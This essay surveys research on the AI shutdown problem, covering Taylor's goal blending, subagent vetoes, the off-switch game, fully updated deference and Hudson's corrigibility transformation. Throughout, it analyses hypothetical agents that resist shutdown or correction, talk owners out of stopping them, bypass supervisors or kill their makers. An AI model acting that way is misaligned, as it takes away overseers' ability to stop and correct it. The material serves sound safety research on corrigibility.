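The only acceptable policy is a fair coin toss between shutting down immediately and making ten paperclips. If the agent is certain to shut down, nobody presses the button, and with the button up it would have done better to make paperclips. If it is certain to make ten paperclips, people press the button, and with the button down it would have done better to shut down. Under the coin toss, each of the two actions appears to be worth 5, while destroying the button appears to be worth 4.5 and pressing it 2.5.

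The agent leaves the button alone but badly overestimates its score. It scores 0 when it shuts down, because nobody presses the button, and 0 when it makes paperclips, because somebody does. In a commenter's solution to a ten-step version of the game, the agent acts as if it will score about 5.6 but averages 1.1.

*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* suggests taking the channel's probabilities from a fixed background policy, such as taking random actions, instead of the agent's own policy. But people may have no reason to stop an agent that acts at random, in which case the real agent would be so confident that nobody will press the button that it wouldn't check. The note also uses ordinary conditional probabilities where Taylor's design uses do(...). A commenter noticed three years later that this agent would enter a lottery and arrange for the button to be pressed whenever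 it lost, which is the asteroid trick again.

### Choosing q

Taylor's design fixes q in advance, so the designer must decide how much the agent should sacrifice for a press of the switch that may never happen. Two hypothetical decisions show why the choice of q matters.

In the first, the agent chooses between two machines. The one that people can shut down scores 9.5 on the task and 10 on the shutdown goal. The one that nobody can shut down scores 10 on the task and 0 on the shutdown goal. If the task has weight q and the shutdown goal has weight 1 − q, the agent picks the machine that people can shut down when 9.5q + 10(1 − q) is more than 10q, which holds when q is below about 0.95.

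In the second, the agent chooses the size x of a project, from 0 to 1. A project of size x scores 10√x on the task and 10(1 − x) on the shutdown goal, because a bigger project leaves more of a mess if it stops halfway. The agent maximizes

q·10√x + (1 − q)·10(1 − x),

and the best size is x = (q / (2(1 − q)))², up to a limit of 1. It runs the whole project only if q is at least 2/3.

| q | Machine | Share of the project it runs |
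|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Can be shut down | 5% |
| 0.5 | Can be shut down | 25% |
| 0.6 | Can be shut down | 56% |
| 0.8 | Can be shut down | 100% |
| 0.96 | Can't be shut down | 100% |

A designer who wants a full-sized project and a machine with an off switch can therefore use any q between 0.67 and 0.95. Utility indifference corresponds to a q of almost exactly 1, which is above this range.

The range exists because q sets the rate at which the agent trades shutdown points for task points. The agent gives up a shutdown point whenever it gains more than (1 − q)/q task points in return. Choosing the machine without an off switch adds half a task point but loses 10 shutdown points, a gain of 0.05 task points per shutdown point lost. For the last bit of the project, the gain is 0.5. When q is 0.8, the threshold is 0.25, so the agent refuses the first trade and accepts the second.

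No value of q works if the trade the designer wants to forbid gains as much on the task, per point lost on the shutdown goal, as the trade the designer wants to allow. This happens if the machine with the off switch scores only 5 on the task, because doing without the switch then also gains 0.5 per point. It also happens if the project is ten times as harmful to the shutdown goal, so that its last bit gains only 0.05 per point. A real agent would make thousands of decisions, and one value of q would have to suit them all. When none does, the fault may lie in the shutdown goal, for instance if it penalizes an unstoppable machine too little.

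Changing the units moves the range but doesn't eliminate it. If the designer multiplies all the shutdown scores by 10, q has to be between 0.952 and 0.995, and an agent with q at 0.8 runs only 4 percent of the project. If the designer divides the scores by 10 instead, the same agent picks the machine that nobody can shut down.

A low q greatly reduces the agent's expected score when presses are rare. If the real chance of a press is 1 percent, running the whole project has an expected score of 9.9, while the quarter-sized project that the agent picks at q = 0.5 scores about 5. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem generally impose a high "safety tax" on performance. In these two decisions the tax is small if q is within the range, because the agent loses only half a point by choosing the machine with the off switch.

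### Bad bets and missed warnings

Taylor pointed out two failures of the design. The first is that the agent accepts bad bets, because it counts only the cases in which the die overrides the button, and in those cases the button's position doesn't depend on whether anyone pushed it.

Suppose the owner is equally likely to push the button or leave it. A neighbor offers a bet that applies only if the button goes down. The neighbor will give the agent three spools of wire if nobody pushed it, and the agent will give the neighbor two if somebody did. In the cases the agent counts, the owner pushed the button half the time, so the agent expects to gain half a spool and accepts. In reality, when the button goes down, somebody has almost certainly pushed it, so the agent loses two spools nearly every time.

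The agent also ignores evidence about whether the button will go down. A commenter on Olah and Taylor's rule imagines that the agent sees a coin toss before making either a paperclip or a staple. The button then goes down if and only if the coin landed heads. Suppose a paperclip is worth 3 if the button goes down, a staple is worth 2 if it stays up, and anything else is worth 0. An agent that used the coin would average 2.5. Under the rule, the agent treats the coin as no evidence about the button, so it always makes paperclips and averages 1.5.

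Another commenter replies that this is the rule's purpose, since the coin matters only through the button. But people would like an agent that sees signs of a coming shutdown, concludes that its goal may be wrong, and limits the damage without trying to influence the decision. Taylor's agent can't do this, because q stays the same however much the owner complains about paperclips.

### People who fight back when the button fails

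The second failure is more serious because it leads the agent to manipulate people. The first term of the agent's goal concerns cases in which the button has jammed. In some of those cases, the owner pushes the button, nothing happens, and the owner tries to stop the agent another way.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the owner will want to stop the agent at noon. If the button jams, the owner cuts the power, and the agent's paperclip score drops from 10 to 2. Leaving the owner alone then gives an expected paperclip score of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. The agent could instead use the morning to persuade the owner never to want to stop it, which would take enough effort to lower its score by 1, leaving 9. If this doesn't affect the shutdown goal, the agent will do it at any q above 0.

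To avoid a power cut if the button fails, the agent talks its owner out of stopping it. But the button nearly always works, and an owner who has been persuaded won't press it. The agent therefore prevents the press even though it has no interest in the button.

Taylor considered telling people not to fight back if the button fails, but thought this would be brittle and unrealistic. Both failures have the same cause. If ε is one in a million, the agent disregards 999,998 cases in every million, and in the cases it considers, what people want is strangely related to what the button does.

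### Two subagents with vetoes

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a forum post by John Wentworth and David Lorell, uses the same two counterfactuals without adding them. Their AI contains two subagents. One maximizes E[u1 | do(unpressed)], where u1 is the task goal, and the other maximizes E[u2 | do(pressed)], where u2 is the shutdown goal. The subagents must agree on each action, and if either vetoes it, the AI takes a default action.

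Wentworth and Lorell expect three things to follow:

1. The subagents bet all their influence on the button. The first is willing to hand over control if the button goes down, because it acts as if that can't happen, and the second makes the opposite promise.
2. Before the press, the AI does nothing that either subagent considers worse than the default. It therefore won't build a helper that pursues only the task, if that would make a later shutdown worse.
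3. Neither subagent tries to influence the button, because each acts as if nothing in the world can affect it. Wentworth and Lorell are least confident of this, partly because bets with outsiders might create a motive.

Vetoes have an advantage over q in the choice of machine. The shutdown subagent vetoes the machine that nobody can shut down as long as the default gives the subagent more than 0, regardless of the units the designer uses to score the two goals.

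The disadvantage is that the shutdown subagent can veto every project. It does so if the default is to do nothing, because it gets 10 from the default and less than 10 from a project of any size. If the default gave it only 5, it would accept a project of up to half the full size, and a half-size project scores 7.1 on the task. The default therefore affects the trade-off between the two goals much as q did, and the designer still has to choose it. Wentworth and Lorell regard this choice as the most important new problem in their design.

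A reader commenting on the proposal suggests adding an option in which the AI does nothing and the shutdown subagent receives an extra point. The subagents could then agree to toss a fair coin between that option and a project of one tenth the full size, giving the shutdown subagent an average of (11 + 9)/2 = 10. But the task subagent would average only 1.6, and the size of the bonus would be one more number to choose.

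Another reader worries that vetoes will block investment. Suppose the default scores 0 at every step, while investing scores −1 now and 10 at every later step. A subagent that is certain of a shutdown at the second step will count only the −1. The reply is that the shutdown subagent has a different goal, which may not count that loss at all. This seems right, but the AI can then invest only in ways that leave a shutdown no worse than the default would, which rules out many large investments.

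It is also unclear how the subagents would divide the gains from agreeing. Wentworth and Lorell would like the task subagent to have most of the bargaining power. A commenter objects that a subagent with a true veto can demand an equal share and threaten to block anything else. According to another comment, subagents who bargain well should end up acting together like a single expected utility maximizer. Its probability of a press, which is equivalent to 1 − q, would mostly reflect the subagents' bargaining power rather than the evidence.

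An agent with this design still makes the bad bets. One proposed fix adds a third subagent that has accurate beliefs and cares only about winning money from the other two, but nobody has shown that this subagent would leave the button alone. The resistance problem also remains. The task subagent still wants to pacify an owner who might cut the power after the button jams, and the shutdown subagent has no reason to object if a shutdown would go equally well whether or not the owner is pacified.

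The subagents also don't protect the physical button, since each would remain certain of the button's position even if somebody removed it. But both want an accurate reading of the button, because each expects the reading to be in its favor. Wentworth and Lorell also don't try to make the AI protect the people who would press the button.

If people could press the button at any time, the agent would need a subagent for each possible time of the first press. A commenter doubts that this approach would work for an AI that takes many kinds of requests, because it would need an enormous number of subagents, and at least one would almost certainly veto even if each had only a small chance of doing so.

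### Bargaining without the counterfactuals

A.H. (2024), in *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem*, tested whether bargaining alone could solve that problem. The agent maximizes the expected product of a task utility and a shutdown utility. The shutdown utility is 0 if the agent disobeys a press of the switch, which makes the product 0, so the agent always shuts down when asked.

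But before the press, the agent still weights the two outcomes by their real probabilities. Suppose the task utility is 0.9 if the agent carries on and 0.3 if it shuts down, and the shutdown utility is 1 in both cases. The outcome without a press is then worth 0.9 and the outcome with one is worth 0.3, so the agent will accept some loss to prevent a press. Lowering the shutdown utility for the no-press case to one third would make the two outcomes equally valuable, but only until the task utilities changed. A.H. concludes that this agent has the same problem that Soares and colleagues found in the plain blend.

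Wentworth replied that the do(...) operators were "the main piece missing" from this version, and that they remove the incentive to manipulate the button. The calculation supports this. Bargaining determines how much each goal gets, but the agent ignores its effect on the button only if its goal cuts the link between its actions and the button.

### Why control passes to the subagent that was right

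The bet that Wentworth and Lorell expect is a case of a general theorem. In *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), Critch and Russell studied an agent that serves two people with different goals and beliefs. In their example, Alice and Bob will share a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green.

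If Alice and Bob's robot splits the cake, each gets a utility of 20. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this second policy, although neither cares about the color. Critch and Russell prove that no agent can follow it by maximizing a fixed weighted sum of the two utilities.

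An agent has to adjust its weights to reach a policy that can't be improved for one person without making it worse for the other. It multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that this person's beliefs gave to what the agent has since observed. Suppose the weights start equal, and Alice gave a red cake a probability of 0.9 while Bob gave it 0.1. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Alice now has 90 percent of the total weight, so the agent gives her the whole cake. If the two people have the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the agent maximizes Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

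The theorem explains both what works in these designs and what doesn't. The task subagent starts with a weight of q and the shutdown subagent with 1 − q. The task subagent assigned probability 0 to a press, so a press multiplies its weight by 0 and leaves the shutdown subagent in full control. If the button stays up, the shutdown subagent's weight falls to 0 instead, and the task subagent takes full control. The change of goal at noon therefore doesn't need a separate rule.

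Before noon, both subagents make the same predictions about everything except the button. They assign the same probability to the owner walking toward the button looking worried, so seeing this happen doesn't change the weights, and the agent can't respond to the warning.

The theorem also shows why such deals can be bad for everyone. If the cake is actually equally likely to be either color, the bet gives Alice and Bob an average of 15 each, less than the 20 they would get by splitting it. They accept because each is overconfident. Critch and Russell must assume that the two people keep disagreeing even when each knows what the other believes. The designers of the subagents build in that disagreement deliberately, which gives them the handover they want at noon but also produces the bad bets with the neighbor.

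### Three tests of human control

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, offer a way to check such designs against a definition. They call Taylor's rule "causal indifference". They consider an AI that acts, may receive a request to shut down, and acts again, and they set three tests:

- **Obedience.** If something sets the human's request to "shut down", the AI shuts down with certainty, along with any agents it has built.
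- **Vigilance.** The human requests a shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, letting the AI continue would be worse for the human than stopping it.
- **Caution.** Shutting the AI down never leaves the human worse off, on average, than a neutral baseline.

The third test is needed because an AI could pass the first two by making itself so indispensable that nobody would sensibly want to stop it. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI that passes all three leaves the human at or above the baseline on average. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists versions of these tests among the requirements for a corrigible AI.

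In Carey and Everitt's version of Taylor's rule, the two goals have equal weight, and the shutdown goal subtracts a penalty k if the AI fails to shut down. They prove that with a large enough k the AI passes all three tests, provided that an obedient policy exists and the rule selects only policies that are cautious and keep the human vigilant. Raising k has the same effect as lowering q, and a similar drawback. With k at a million, the AI will give up a whole point on its task to reduce the chance of a failed shutdown by just over one in a million.

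The biggest advantage of Taylor's rule over utility indifference is obedience. Carey and Everitt can show only that an indifferent AI obeys in situations it expects to arise, and only if every action it might take at first leaves it able to obey later. Under Taylor's rule, it is enough that one obedient policy exists, because the AI then has a reason to choose it. The AI therefore avoids building helpers that would ignore a shutdown.

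The proof assumes vigilance, however, and Carey and Everitt give an example in which that assumption fails. A human operator is equally likely to want the AI on or off, and asks for what they want unless the AI manipulates them, in which case they may fail to ask for a shutdown. The AI manipulates the operator because doing so directly raises its reward, regardless of the effect on the request. The operator ends up with an average of −1/4, when shutting the AI down would have given 0.

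Their chatbot example suggests how this could happen. A chatbot that maximizes the time people spend talking to it has a reason to be as absorbing as possible, and absorbed people are less likely to switch it off. Under Taylor's rule, the chatbot gains nothing from making shutdown less likely, but it has no reason to avoid doing so either.

Carey and Everitt propose making the three tests hard constraints, so that the AI pursues its task only through policies that pass them all. If any such policy exists, the AI passes by definition. But two of the tests, vigilance and caution, depend on what is good for the human. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who could write that down could build an AI to maximize it, and would have much less need for a switch.

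## Whether uncertainty about its goal makes an agent accept correction

The designs so far are meant to stop an agent from caring about its switch. A more ambitious approach is to make the agent unsure of its goal, in the hope that it will want people to be able to use the switch because they know something about the goal that it doesn't. The weights in the blend are then the agent's credences about which goal is right, and an owner who reaches for the switch gives it evidence that it is doing the wrong thing.

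### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines this hope with a small model. A robot is considering one action, whose value to a person is U. The person knows U, but the robot can only assign a probability to each possible value of U. The robot aims to maximize the value to the person. It can act at once, propose the action and wait for the person's decision, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

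| Robot's move | Value if the person would allow the action | Value if the person would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's designers. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice will say yes with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

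Asking beats booking at once by 8 because it avoids a 40 percent chance of a loss that averages 20. It beats switching off by 18 because it keeps the good bookings. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot's incentive to ask is always the smaller of these two gains:

Δ = min( P(U > 0)·E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0)·E[−U | U < 0] ).

The robot's expected gain from asking before it acts is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even a confident robot should therefore ask. For example, if the robot thinks a booking is worth between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5.

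The result depends on whether Alice's answer carries information about U. If she stopped Rob at random half the time, asking in the first example would be worth only 5, and Rob would do better to book without asking. When her answer is informative, Rob has a positive reason to leave the switch working, unlike an agent built on utility indifference.

The proof also assumes that Alice judges the booking correctly, that getting her answer has no downside, that the game lasts one round, and that she is Rob's only source of information about U. Rob's beliefs must also be sound. Later work shows what happens when these assumptions fail.

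### People who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. To study less extreme cases, they model a person who errs mainly when little is at stake, and a robot whose beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive to ask becomes

Δ = σ²·E[s] − |μ|·P(C).

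Here s measures how quickly the probability that the person allows the action rises with U, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of asking an informed person when the robot is unsure. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot becomes less useful if its designer tries to secure obedience by making it less certain than its evidence justifies. They also find that the loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

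Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the bell curve. They show that the robot needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average benefit if good, its average harm if bad, and the person's chance of judging correctly in each case. Rearranging their calculation gives a simple test. The robot should ask rather than act when

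P(bad) × P(stopped | bad) × average harm > P(good) × P(stopped | good) × average benefit.

The left side is the harm that asking prevents, and the right side is the benefit it loses.

In Rob's confident case, the left side is at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, while the right side is 40.5 times Alice's rate of wrongful refusals. If she refuses 2 percent of good bookings, the right side is 0.81, so Rob books without asking even if she catches every bad booking. If she never refuses a good booking but misses half the bad ones, Rob still asks. An agent that expects its plans to be good therefore has more reason to bypass a supervisor who refuses some good plans than one who misses some bad ones.

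Neth gives Alice the same error rate in both directions and finds that Rob stops deferring once that rate exceeds about 1.2 percent. A noisy microphone, which an engineer could fix, might cause such errors. People also lie about what they want, sometimes to themselves, and an AI that understands people will know this. For any error rate above zero, Neth can construct a case in which a sufficiently confident Rob doesn't defer.

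Neth explains that this is consistent with the principle that free information should never make an expected utility maximizer worse off, because learning Alice's answer is different from obeying it. If Alice errs 2 percent of the time, obeying her is worth about 39.7 and booking at once is worth 40. Listening and then deciding is also worth 40, because Rob will book whatever she says. After a refusal, Rob thinks there is only about a 16 percent chance that Alice would like the hotel, but he still books it because the booking is worth 45 on average if she would and loses only 5 if she wouldn't.

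Neth points out that decision rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes can lead an agent to avoid information because it might mislead. Rules for agents without precise probabilities can also lead them to avoid information. An expected utility maximizer may refuse even free information if it thinks it might update its beliefs incorrectly. Real agents have reason to doubt their updating, since exact updating is computationally intractable in general.

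### People who know less than the agent

Alice knows everything relevant to her decision, but a supervisor of a capable AI often won't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study a person and an AI that have the same goal but different information in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In one example, the person wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system is running. The AI has code for deleting them and knows whether that code is legacy or modern. All four combinations of version and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

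| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the person does best to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person then knows that any code the AI asks about is modern, and again allows it only on version 2.0. This is the best plan, and it has the AI bypass the person half the time even though both reason perfectly and want the same thing.

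Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to the person's, and that it never needs to defer if the person's observations add nothing to its own. However, giving the person more information can make the AI defer less.

They show this with three equally likely versions of the operating system and two types of code:

| Operating system | Value of running type A | Value of running type B |
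|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

In this example, the best plan has the AI defer less when the person has better information. If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always ask, and the average value is 1. If the person sees the whole number, the AI should run type A without asking and ask only about type B. The person can then block the one disastrous combination and allow everything else of type B, which raises the average to 4/3.

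Communication helps reliably only if there is enough of it. If the AI can report everything it observes, it can always leave the decision to the person. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which the AI can send only a limited number of messages, and one additional message changes it from always asking to almost never asking. They don't know how often such cases arise in practice.

Judged by the shared goal, the AI is right to bypass the person in these examples. The person may still object, because a payoff for deleting files might leave out other things they care about, such as keeping the final say.

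### Repeated decisions and the price of asking

An agent that expects to make more decisions has something to lose by shutting down. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the game to 100 rounds. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games.) Suppose one action is worth −1 and another is worth 1, but the AI doesn't know this. It proposes the first action, and the person tells it to shut down. The AI learns that the first action is bad, but it stays on because it has 99 more rounds to find a better one.

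Freedman and Gleave fix this case by letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down". A rational person would say "wait" if any other action were worth taking, so the AI can infer from an order to shut down that staying on has no further value.

People judge long plans less reliably, so mistakes are harder to avoid when the AI proposes long plans. The AI could instead ask about one small step at a time, but then it would interrupt its owner before picking up a mug or rinsing a plate. If each question takes time or effort, the AI will sometimes do best to act without asking. In Rob's confident case, asking gains only half a point, so it isn't worthwhile if Alice's time and effort in answering are worth more than that.

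Gleave doubts that people would want an assistant that always asks, and thinks one that asks only when it is really unsure would be more useful, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated. That is reasonable for household chores, but asking only when unsure offers less protection when the agent is confidently wrong, which is when people most need the off switch.

### A poor compromise strengthens the case for deferring

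Rob has only one action to consider, but an agent with several candidate goals must also decide what it would do if it kept working. It has more reason to defer if those goals are hard to combine.

Suppose an agent is unsure which of three equally likely goals is its true one. A policy specialized for one goal scores 10 on that goal and 0 on the others, for an average of 3.3. The best compromise scores 4 on each goal, so the agent would choose that if it had to act alone. If it shuts down, people who know the true goal will pursue it themselves and score 7. They are less skilled than the agent, which could score 10 if it knew the goal too. The agent still lets them stop it, because 7 is more than the 4 it would score by continuing.

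If the compromise scored 8 on each goal, the agent would keep working. With ten goals and a compromise that scores 1.1 on each, the agent would defer to people who scored only slightly more than 1.1. So when a compromise serves every goal badly, the agent at least has a good reason to hand the work to someone who knows which goal is right.

An example from Arbital shows how this argument can fail even when the agent is uncertain. The agent thinks its true goal is to fill the universe with either paperclips or staples, and it gives the two equal weight. With constant returns, filling half the universe with each earns half the maximum score on either goal. People left to themselves would use most of the universe for other things and score close to 0 on both. The half-and-half universe should therefore beat any plausible human plan on the average of the two goals. The agent doesn't know which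 goal is right, but it is confident that shutting down would be worse for both.

So the agent defers only if it believes that people will do well by whichever of its candidate goals is true.

### Fully updated deference

The agent with three goals may also be able to avoid being stopped, find out which goal is true, and then pursue it. Suppose learning the answer lowers its score by 1 point. The agent then scores 10 − 1 = 9, against 7 if it defers, so it resists. It resists whenever learning the answer lowers its score by less than 3 points.

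Arbital calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The agent deferred because people knew something it didn't, and that reason disappears once it has learned what they know. The agent can also predict that it will learn this later, which gives it a reason to avoid being stopped now.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the person in their model is the robot's only source of information about U, and that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide whether to act.

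Designing the agent so that it can't learn the true goal would undermine its reason to defer to people. The agent expects people to do well after a shutdown because it thinks their behavior depends on the true goal. If it does, the agent will learn the goal by watching them. If their behavior reveals nothing because it serves all the candidate goals well, then a good compromise exists, and a more capable agent can probably carry it out better than they can.

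The agent may still be uncertain about its goal after it has learned all it can. It then maximizes a fixed average, like the agent with the sealed coin, and has no further reason to consult anyone.

The comparison between 9 and 7 assumes that people work alone after a shutdown, but they might instead repair the agent and restart it. If the agent expects the repaired version to score 9.5, it should accept the shutdown. This requires the agent to expect that the repair will improve its performance on one of its current candidate goals. If people want to replace all of those goals, the agent will expect the repair to make things worse.

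There is also a case for letting the agent resist correction. If it will learn the true goal and score 9, people are better off letting it continue than stopping it for a score of 7. Fully updated deference is dangerous mainly when the agent will finish learning and still be wrong about the goal.

### When the right goal is missing from the list

Suppose the true goal is a fourth one that the agent gives no weight. The agent still calculates that learning will lead to a score of 9 and shutting down to a score of 7. It resists shutdown, settles on one of its three goals, and may score 0 on the true goal. More evidence can't correct this, because a goal that starts with no weight never gains any.

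Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem by imagining an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. Its best guess is blue. When its makers try to shut it down, they point out that it may have the color wrong, and that they would use plenty of their favorite color if it left the universe to them. The AI asks which color they like, and when they say red, it kills them and makes red paperclips. It was uncertain about people's preferences and wanted to learn them, but every goal it considered possible involved paperclips.

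Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows how a programming error could have the same effect. An AI can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky route worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The risky route's worth depends on a fact about the person's values that the AI can learn from the person's instructions. In 10 percent of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the AI calculates the risky route's two possible values as 2 and 54.

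A faulty AI takes the risky route whatever it learns, because both of its candidate values are above 1. In half of these cases, or 5 percent of all cases, the result is −50. This lowers the average by 2.5, and no outcome is worth more than 2, so the person loses on average. Carey then adds an off switch in several ways, and in each of them shutting down is worth 0 to the person.

| Design | What the faulty AI does when people want to stop it | Can the person expect to gain overall? |
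|---|---|---|
| The AI decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | No |
| Fixed code makes the AI obey | Shuts down | Yes, for example 0.9 |
| Fixed code, but the AI can avoid situations where the switch works | Avoids them | No |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does an AI without the fault | No, the average is 0 |

The 0.9 is the average result of ordering the AI to take the safe route and then ordering a shutdown if it doesn't. In 90 percent of cases the AI works and earns 1. In the other 10 percent it is faulty, shuts down and earns 0.

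The AI's uncertainty doesn't help in the first design because the error is in how it interprets every possible answer. Carey also describes an AI that obeys people for a trial period and checks how well it can predict their choices, which is meant to detect a faulty model. But if the AI classifies a good action and a bad one as the same action, it will predict people's choices perfectly during the trial, then take the bad action forever afterwards.

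### What defenders of assistance games reply

Astral Codex Ten published an exchange between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in which Russell answered the argument about fully updated deference. According to Russell, an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He said they should start it with assumptions that rule out very little. He added that if the AI ended up with a goal close enough to the right one to give people 99.9 percent of the possible value, they would probably still be much better off than if they had relied on their own efforts.

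Whether a small error in the goal is harmless depends on how one measures the error. Russell measures it by results, so a small error is harmless by definition. But a small error in the goal's formula can change the results greatly, just as changing a weight from 0.59 to 0.61 can leave the factory without any staples.

Russell also applies the off-switch game to an AI's plan to stay on so that it can learn more. If the plan might do harm, for example because the AI is blocking a railway line, the AI should propose it and let people decide. Russell sees no problem if the plan is guaranteed to be harmless.

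This reply works only if the agent thinks staying on might be worse than stopping. In the example with three goals, staying on scores 9 and stopping scores 7 whichever goal is true, so an order to stop can't change the agent's decision. Suppose we add a fourth goal with a weight of 1 percent, under which staying on scores 0 and stopping scores 7. People always order a stop if this goal is true, and sometimes order one by mistake if it isn't. The agent should obey if an order raises the fourth goal's probability above 2/9, since the expected score for staying on is then below 7. An order does this if people mistakenly order a stop less than about 3.5 percent of the time when the fourth goal is false. If the fourth goal starts with no weight, the agent never obeys, because no order can raise that goal's probability above zero.

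So weak assumptions can make an agent defer to people, but only if it gives enough weight to the possibility that it is badly wrong and trusts people not to stop it needlessly. Neth objects that designers turned to assistance games because they couldn't write down the right goal, and choosing the right starting probabilities is presumably just as hard.

Yudkowsky thinks no rule anyone can currently state would lead an AI to the right goal. In his view, the AI would eventually decide that further evidence wasn't worth collecting, while its average goal was still far from what people value. It would also foresee this and defend itself in advance.

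Russell replies that teaching a machine to find people's values is much easier than writing them all down, just as writing a method for calculating square roots is easier than guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that this is progress toward an AI that people would never need to stop. But he argues that an AI with a perfect learning rule still wouldn't let people stop it, and an AI with an imperfect rule wouldn't let them correct the rule.

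Other defenders accept part of this criticism. In a comment on Freedman and Gleave's post, Rohin Shah says the best policies in assistance games would tend to avoid shutdown, and suggests guarding against wrong models by including many different ones. A commenter on *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* agrees with the post's main point but doesn't find fully updated deference a very compelling objection.

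Carey wants the off switch to depend on as little of the system as possible. A small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, would detect shutdown commands and override everything else, and the AI would have a slight incentive to keep the module. Carey thinks such a system could probably fit within an assistance game. People using the switch would then not have to rely on the AI having the right candidate goals, the right probabilities or a correct model of their mistakes.

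## Goal designs that do not average

An agent that averages its goals will give up some of one for enough of another, so Taylor's design needed a value of q that protected the off switch without shrinking the project. Some researchers have tried designs that don't average goals. Their agents are tested, like the blended ones, on whether they work well before anyone uses the switch, keep it possible to switch them off, and leave the button alone.

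### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Rubi Hudson gives an agent the power to refuse a change of goal, then removes its reason to use that power. *Defining Corrigible and Useful Goals*, an earlier forum post by Hudson, compares this to replacing a "Shutdown" button with a "Please Shut Down" button.

Suppose the factory's agent scores 10 if it keeps running and 0 if it shuts down, and the owner is equally likely to press the button or leave it alone. Blocking the button always works but loses the agent one point, while refusing a request loses it nothing.

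| Action | Value under the original goal | Value under the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone and refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the button alone and accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Block the button and refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Block the button and accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, the agent refuses requests but has no reason to block the button, because it can refuse without losing anything. The transformed goal scores each action as if the agent had refused, then adds a small bonus for accepting, here 0.1. The agent therefore does the same work as before but now accepts requests. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a request arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one.

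Hudson's formula for the reward is

R(a) = Q(a, refuse) + δ·(1 if the agent accepts, 0 if it refuses).

Q(a, refuse) is the total future reward, measured by its original goal, that the agent predicts if it takes action a, refuses any request and keeps pursuing that goal. δ is the bonus. The agent cares only about this one reward, which it receives after choosing an action and before carrying it out. The prediction covers the distant future, so the agent can still make long-term plans. But later events can't change the reward it has already received, so it gains nothing by tampering with its own goal or beliefs.

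The design also avoids the mechanical arm trick, in which an agent arranged for the arm to press the button after every bad coin toss, so that no press meant good news. Here the agent predicts what would happen if it refused. If the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, refusing would still leave the agent in a world where the coin landed tails, so the arm doesn't raise the prediction.

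### What the proof requires

Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and that, until the first request arrives, the agent does as well by its original goal as it would have done without the transformation. The proof needs several conditions:

- The original goal must not value its own survival for its own sake.
- The world must respond to an action in the same way whichever goal the agent has, apart from some chance that a goal stays in place.
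- The agent must be able to refuse for free, and every other way of preventing a request must lose it something.

The forum post also assumes that the agent judges actions by what they cause. Hudson thinks training will probably produce such agents but knows of no method that reliably does so.

The condition about other ways of preventing a request can easily fail. If the agent can make one more paperclip out of the button's wiring, the transformed goal favors taking the button apart. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent a shutdown as a side effect of something else, and that it may do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop. In the post's extreme case, a corrigible paperclip maximizer has already started taking over the world when someone says "please stop", and it happily stops.

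Before the switch, this agent behaves much like one built on utility indifference. It pursues only its current goal, so it would still bend the last of the wire into paperclips at one minute to noon.

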